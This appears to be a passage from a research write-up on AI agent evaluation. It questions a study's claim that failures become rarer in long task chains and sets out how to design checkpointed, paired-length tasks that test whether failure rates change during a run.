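Their results are weaker evidence than they seem that failures become rarer in long tasks. The models passed 74% of the 20-subtask chains, but would have passed only 41% if they had failed each subtask as often as they did when it stood alone. However, the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier steps it depends on, so a model can pass a chain without completing every subtask. Successful runs on these chains typically made just 14 tool calls. Leaving out the chains that no model passed probably widens the gap as well.

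The run logs show that in 77% of the failed runs on the remaining 20-subtask chains, the model had done the work correctly but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two chains. Neither a constant failure rate per subtask nor a steadily rising or falling one would describe such failures well.

### What an evaluation has to record

An evaluator has to record results partway through each run to find out whether the failure rate changes during a task. A basic test within a run needs only two checkpoints, with the second at twice the human time of the first. Testing the prefix assumption also requires tasks of different lengths that begin the same way.

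One suitable task is a programming project with four features. The short version asks for the first two features, and the long version asks for all four. The same hidden tests check the first two features in both versions. The agent should have to submit the features in order. Otherwise, an agent with the long version might reasonably start with the fourth feature, and the checkpoint would wrongly count this as a failure.

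The evaluator could also make two forms of the long version, one that gives the agent all the instructions at the start and one that reveals each feature only when it is due. If only the first form lowers success on the early features, the longer instructions are probably the cause.

This needn't take very many runs. Zhao repeatedly split an experiment's 100 problems in half and ran each half at a different length, with eight runs per problem. The test detected the difference in all 200 splits of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another. Running the same tasks at both lengths makes the test more sensitive and can reveal length effects that cancel out on average.

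Some information about the runs and tasks is needed too:

- when each run started and which runs were repeats, to check whether runs that started together tend to agree
- whether each human time is a measurement or an estimate
- the number of tokens in each version's instructions and files
- the results for every task, including those that all or no models solved.

Agents can repair their mistakes, so failing a checkpoint doesn't always mean failing the task. The evaluator should save the agent's files at each checkpoint and run the early tests again at the end. If a feature fails its tests at a checkpoint but passes them at the end, the agent recovered. If it still fails at the end, the saved files show roughly when the lasting error first appeared.
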